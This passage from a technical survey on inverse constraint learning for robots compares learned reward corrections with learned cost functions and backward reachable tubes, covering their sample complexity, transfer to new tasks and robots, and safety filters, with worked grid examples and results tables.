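The innermost problem finds the policy with the highest reward after subtracting λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. The middle problem adjusts λ, raising it while the policy exceeds its cost limit. The outermost problem looks for the cost function under which the demonstrator compares most favorably with that policy. Each problem's answer depends on the other two, which makes training difficult.

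Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that λ and *c* appear only as a product. If the algorithm can make *c* as large as it likes, it doesn't need λ:

$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\, J(\pi_E,\, r - c) - J(\pi,\, r - c) \,\big]$$

This is ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. The term −*c* is a correction added to the task reward so that the demonstrator's safe behaviour becomes optimal.

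The two problems have the same solution value if the allowed cost functions form a convex cone, which means in particular that whenever *c* is allowed, so is λ*c* for every λ ≥ 0. Setting λ = 1 in the three-level problem gives the two-level one, so the three-level maximum is at least as large as the two-level maximum. Conversely, the single cost function λ*c* in the two-level problem can replace any λ and *c* in the three-level one, so the two-level maximum is at least as large as the three-level maximum.

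The condition rules out networks whose output is limited to between 0 and 1, which earlier methods used. Suppose only the wet cell on the two-route grid may have a cost, and this cost is at most 1. The short route then earns at least −5 and the detour −6, so no allowed correction explains the detours. Hugessen and colleagues therefore set no fixed limit on the cost, and penalise the network for giving a cost to anything the demonstrator did.

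Hugessen and colleagues tested reward correction on the five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Even a basic version broke the constraints less often on average than the three-level maximum-entropy method, and the full version also collected significantly more reward before the first violation. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the three-level method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly, so they could not tell how much of the advantage came from removing a level. They concluded that reward correction can compete with the more complicated method, but did not claim that it is always better.

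*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a trial in Duckietown, a model town for small robot cars. The known reward was for speed, and a correction to it was learned from demonstrations by a program that kept to the right-hand lane. On a large loop in simulation, the car with the correction spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car rewarded only for speed, though it still left the lane at times. Two other cars, one with a hand-designed reward and one that inferred its whole reward from scratch, were fairly good at staying in the lane but made little progress. A real robot using the policy with the correction also got through a few turns of a similar loop.

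### When a new task cancels the correction

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that a reward correction is easier to learn. They calculated how many samples are enough to estimate, to within ε, the set of all corrections that fit the demonstrator, and compared this with a similar result for cost functions:

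$$n_{\text{correction}} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2 |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad n_{\text{cost}} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2 |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2}\right)$$

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, σ depends on the sizes of the rewards and costs, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Apart from the constants, the bound for cost functions is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9. The extra samples go into estimating which actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's, since a constraint has to forbid exactly those actions. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a cost function always needs more data. However, reward correction also converged faster in the experiments.

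A correction to the reward can stop working when the task changes. In Yue and colleagues' example, a path through an unsafe state earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, but the demonstrator takes the safe one. A correction of −1 − β at the unsafe state explains this choice for any β above zero, because it lowers the unsafe path's total to 1 − β. If the unsafe path earns 2 + β before the correction in a new environment and the safe path earns 1 − β, the same correction leaves the unsafe path with a total of 1, which makes it the better path. A robot that had learned a ban on the unsafe state would still avoid it under the new rewards.

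They also worked this out on a grid of ten cells with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal is worth 10, one cell on the direct route is forbidden, and the learned correction for entering it is −3. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves from four cells are less reliable. The table gives the values of the two options at the cell just before the forbidden one.

| | Straight on, through the forbidden cell | Round the forbidden cell |
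|---|---|---|
| Old environment, no correction | 4.90 | 2.40 |
| Old environment, with correction | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| New environment, with correction | 6.80 | 4.05 |

Doubling the goal reward alone would have sent the robot through the forbidden cell. An engineer who noticed the change could also double the correction, which would reduce 6.80 to 3.80 and make the robot go around the cell. But this works only when the new task changes everything in roughly the same proportion. It would not help in the building with the longer dry route, where only one option has become worse.

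The experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. During training, 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction and the goal was worth 1. In the new environments, 10 per cent of moves were random and the goal was worth between 2 and 15. The learned corrections produced unsafe policies in these environments, while the learned cost functions produced policies that avoided the forbidden cells and earned about as much as the expert.

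Yue and colleagues tested a smaller change on a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that had to stay out of a blocked region. They raised its rewards by 10 per cent and added noise to its observations. The correction had prevented violations before the change but no longer did so afterwards, while the cost function transferred better.

Hugessen and colleagues had already answered this objection. An engineer can move the correction out of the reward by using the learned *c* as the cost function of a constrained MDP and letting a new λ adjust to the new task. They conclude that learning the constraint through IRL does not reduce transferability. If the robot with *w* = 3.39 treats that number as a cost and has a cost ceiling of zero, it walks the 14 steps like the other robot.

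Yue and colleagues tested corrections that stayed in the reward, so their results don't refute this proposal. Hugessen and colleagues tested their method only in the environments where it had learned. Reusing a correction as a hard constraint also requires it to be exactly zero wherever the robot is allowed to go. A stray value of 0.01 on a dry cell hardly matters as a penalty, but a constraint with a ceiling of zero would bar the robot from that cell. Raising the ceiling would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how high to set it.

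### What a learned ban guarantees

Yue and colleagues proved that a learned hard constraint still gives partial protection in a new environment. They consider critical actions, which would earn more reward than the demonstrator's choice but break the true constraint. Any cost function that fits the demonstrations must give these actions a positive cost, so limiting cost to zero forbids them. The learned constraint therefore still prevents any action that is critical in both the old and new environments, whatever the new rewards and dynamics are.

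The guarantee does not cover actions that become attractive only in the new task. Suppose the two-route building has a storeroom off the top row that nobody may enter. It is a dead end, so people walking from S to G have no reason to go in, and their trips provide no evidence of a ban. If the robot's next job is to fetch a parcel from the storeroom, the constraint it learned may not prevent it from entering.

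When the cost ceiling is above zero, even the overlapping critical actions no longer provide the guarantee. Yue and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out discounting. The true cost of a state is 1 and the ceiling is 0.8, so the demonstrator never goes there. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this behaviour equally well. In a new environment, the robot slips aside on 10 per cent of its attempts to enter the state. The true expected cost of an attempt is now 0.9, which is still above the ceiling, but the expected cost under the learned value is 0.765, so the robot makes the attempt.

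A learned cost with a positive ceiling still has an advantage over a correction, because changing only the reward does not affect the cost. On one of the grids, Yue and colleagues raised the value of the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the learned cost stayed safe throughout.

A robot could easily stay safe in a new environment by refusing to do anything that nobody had demonstrated, so Yue and colleagues also bounded how much reward a robot loses by using the learned cost there. The loss is small if the true constraint is the same, the dynamics are similar and the estimated cost is accurate. This result assumes that the robot acts with some randomness, so that it keeps exploring every permitted state.

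### States from which failure is unavoidable

A ban on a state helps only if the robot can still avoid that state, and a fast-moving robot may be unable to stop in time. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, therefore distinguish two sets of states. The failure set *F* contains the states in which the robot has already failed, such as those in which a car is touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, however well it acts:

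$$\mathrm{BRT}(F) = \{\, s : \text{for every control policy, some disturbance takes the robot from } s \text{ into } F \,\}$$

The disturbance stands for things like wind and friction, and the definition assumes the worst case. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same definition with a time limit.

Take the heavy robot from the discussion of control barrier functions, which needs time to brake before a line it must not pass. At speed *v*, with brakes that slow it by at most *b* metres per second every second, it is in the tube whenever its distance *d* from the line is less than its stopping distance:

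$$d < \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The failure set depends only on where the line is, but the tube also depends on the brakes.

Qadri and colleagues show that constraint inference recovers the tube. They first prove that the best policies are the same whether a demonstrator has to avoid only the failure set or the whole tube. A policy that is guaranteed to avoid failure never enters the tube, because no policy has that guarantee from inside it. Conversely, a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which is part of the tube. Since the two rules permit the same policies, we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which one the person was following.

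Their theorem shows which of the two sets the algorithm picks. It assumes a demonstrator who earns as much reward as possible while keeping their choices as varied as possible, as in the maximum-entropy model. The argument has three steps:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and also varies its choices, so it visits every state with some probability.
2. The demonstrator never enters the tube, but visits every state outside it with some probability.
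3. The algorithm trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's. The best classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite exactly where the demonstrator never goes, which is the tube.

The second step is the least realistic, because no real person visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many tasks with the same constraint cover more of these states. Where the demonstrations leave gaps, the algorithm may forbid safe states.

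To test the theorem, the researchers simulated a nimble car and a sluggish car, each of which had to get past a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed it. The nimble car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the sluggish one. It could also reverse faster than the disturbance could push it, while the sluggish car could barely reverse. For each car, they used the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to infer a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They also calculated the true tube on a grid of 8 million states.

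The nimble car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was clearly larger. Both learned constraints resembled the tubes, with some errors where demonstrations were few. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed the difference between the tube and the failure set because it mostly used agile robots.

Learning the tube is useful for the robot that gave the demonstrations, because a safety filter has to intervene before failure becomes unavoidable. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) built such a filter by inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations, using it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and training a control barrier function on the labels. The table compares the filter's collision rates with those of one trained on correct labels.

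| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels (%) | Collisions, correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 |

The inferred labels worked well on the simpler systems. The quadrotor, with six state variables, collided far more often, although a slower training procedure reduced its collision rate to 9.3 per cent. For the robot that could stop at once, the tube is the same as the failure set. In that case the method found the obstacle, but it also marked distant areas as forbidden because no demonstration had entered them.

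### Moving the constraint to another robot

Suppose a nimble robot can brake at 4 m/s² and a sluggish one at 1 m/s². At 2 m/s, the nimble robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and the sluggish one needs 2 metres. A constraint learned from the nimble robot therefore permits travelling at this speed 0.6 metres from a line the robot must not cross. If the sluggish robot uses the constraint to check only whether its current state is allowed, it will pass the check at 0.6 metres and then cross the line.

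A sluggish robot that plans ahead with its own dynamics can use the same constraint safely. Its planner will find that every path from that state leads somewhere forbidden, so the robot will start to brake 2 metres away. Qadri and colleagues make this point about a constraint learned from a perfectly agile robot. That constraint is just the failure set, and their first result shows that avoiding it leads to the same best policies as avoiding the sluggish robot's own tube.

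They also say that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot would make a sluggish one too cautious, but this doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. They assume that the sluggish robot's tube contains the other robot's tube. Any policy that keeps the sluggish robot out of its own tube therefore already satisfies the learned constraint, so the constraint doesn't restrict it any further.

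When a planner ignores momentum, a robot can clip corners even with a perfect map, as happened in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues. Their robots couldn't change velocity instantly, but the planner picked the shortest path through the free cells as if they could, and a simple controller then tried to follow it.

A constraint learned on a sluggish robot is too strict for a nimble one. The nimble robot has to stay 2 metres from the line at a speed where 0.5 metres would be enough. Planning ahead doesn't help, because the constraint forbids states that are safe for this robot. If the forbidden region fills a narrow passage, the robot may have no permitted route.

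Qadri and colleagues liken learning the tube rather than the failure set to learning a value function rather than a reward. The tube and the value function both make it easier to act well in the original setting, but both depend on its dynamics. For future work, they suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The result should be closer to the failure set, and each new robot could compute its own tube from it.

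The choice of robots would matter. If two robots differ only in how hard they can brake, the states that both constraints forbid are just the tube of the robot with better brakes, so the other robot's demonstrations add nothing. Combining demonstrations from a robot that brakes well and one that turns well would reveal more.

Another suggestion is to learn constraints from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics, as IRL often does with rewards. *ILCL* (2025) moves toward this by learning rules about the order and timing of events as logical formulas. When the researchers applied the learned rules in new environments, the average violation rate was 7.8 per cent, close to the rate with the true rules. This rate is low for a learned constraint but too high for a limit that a robot must never break.
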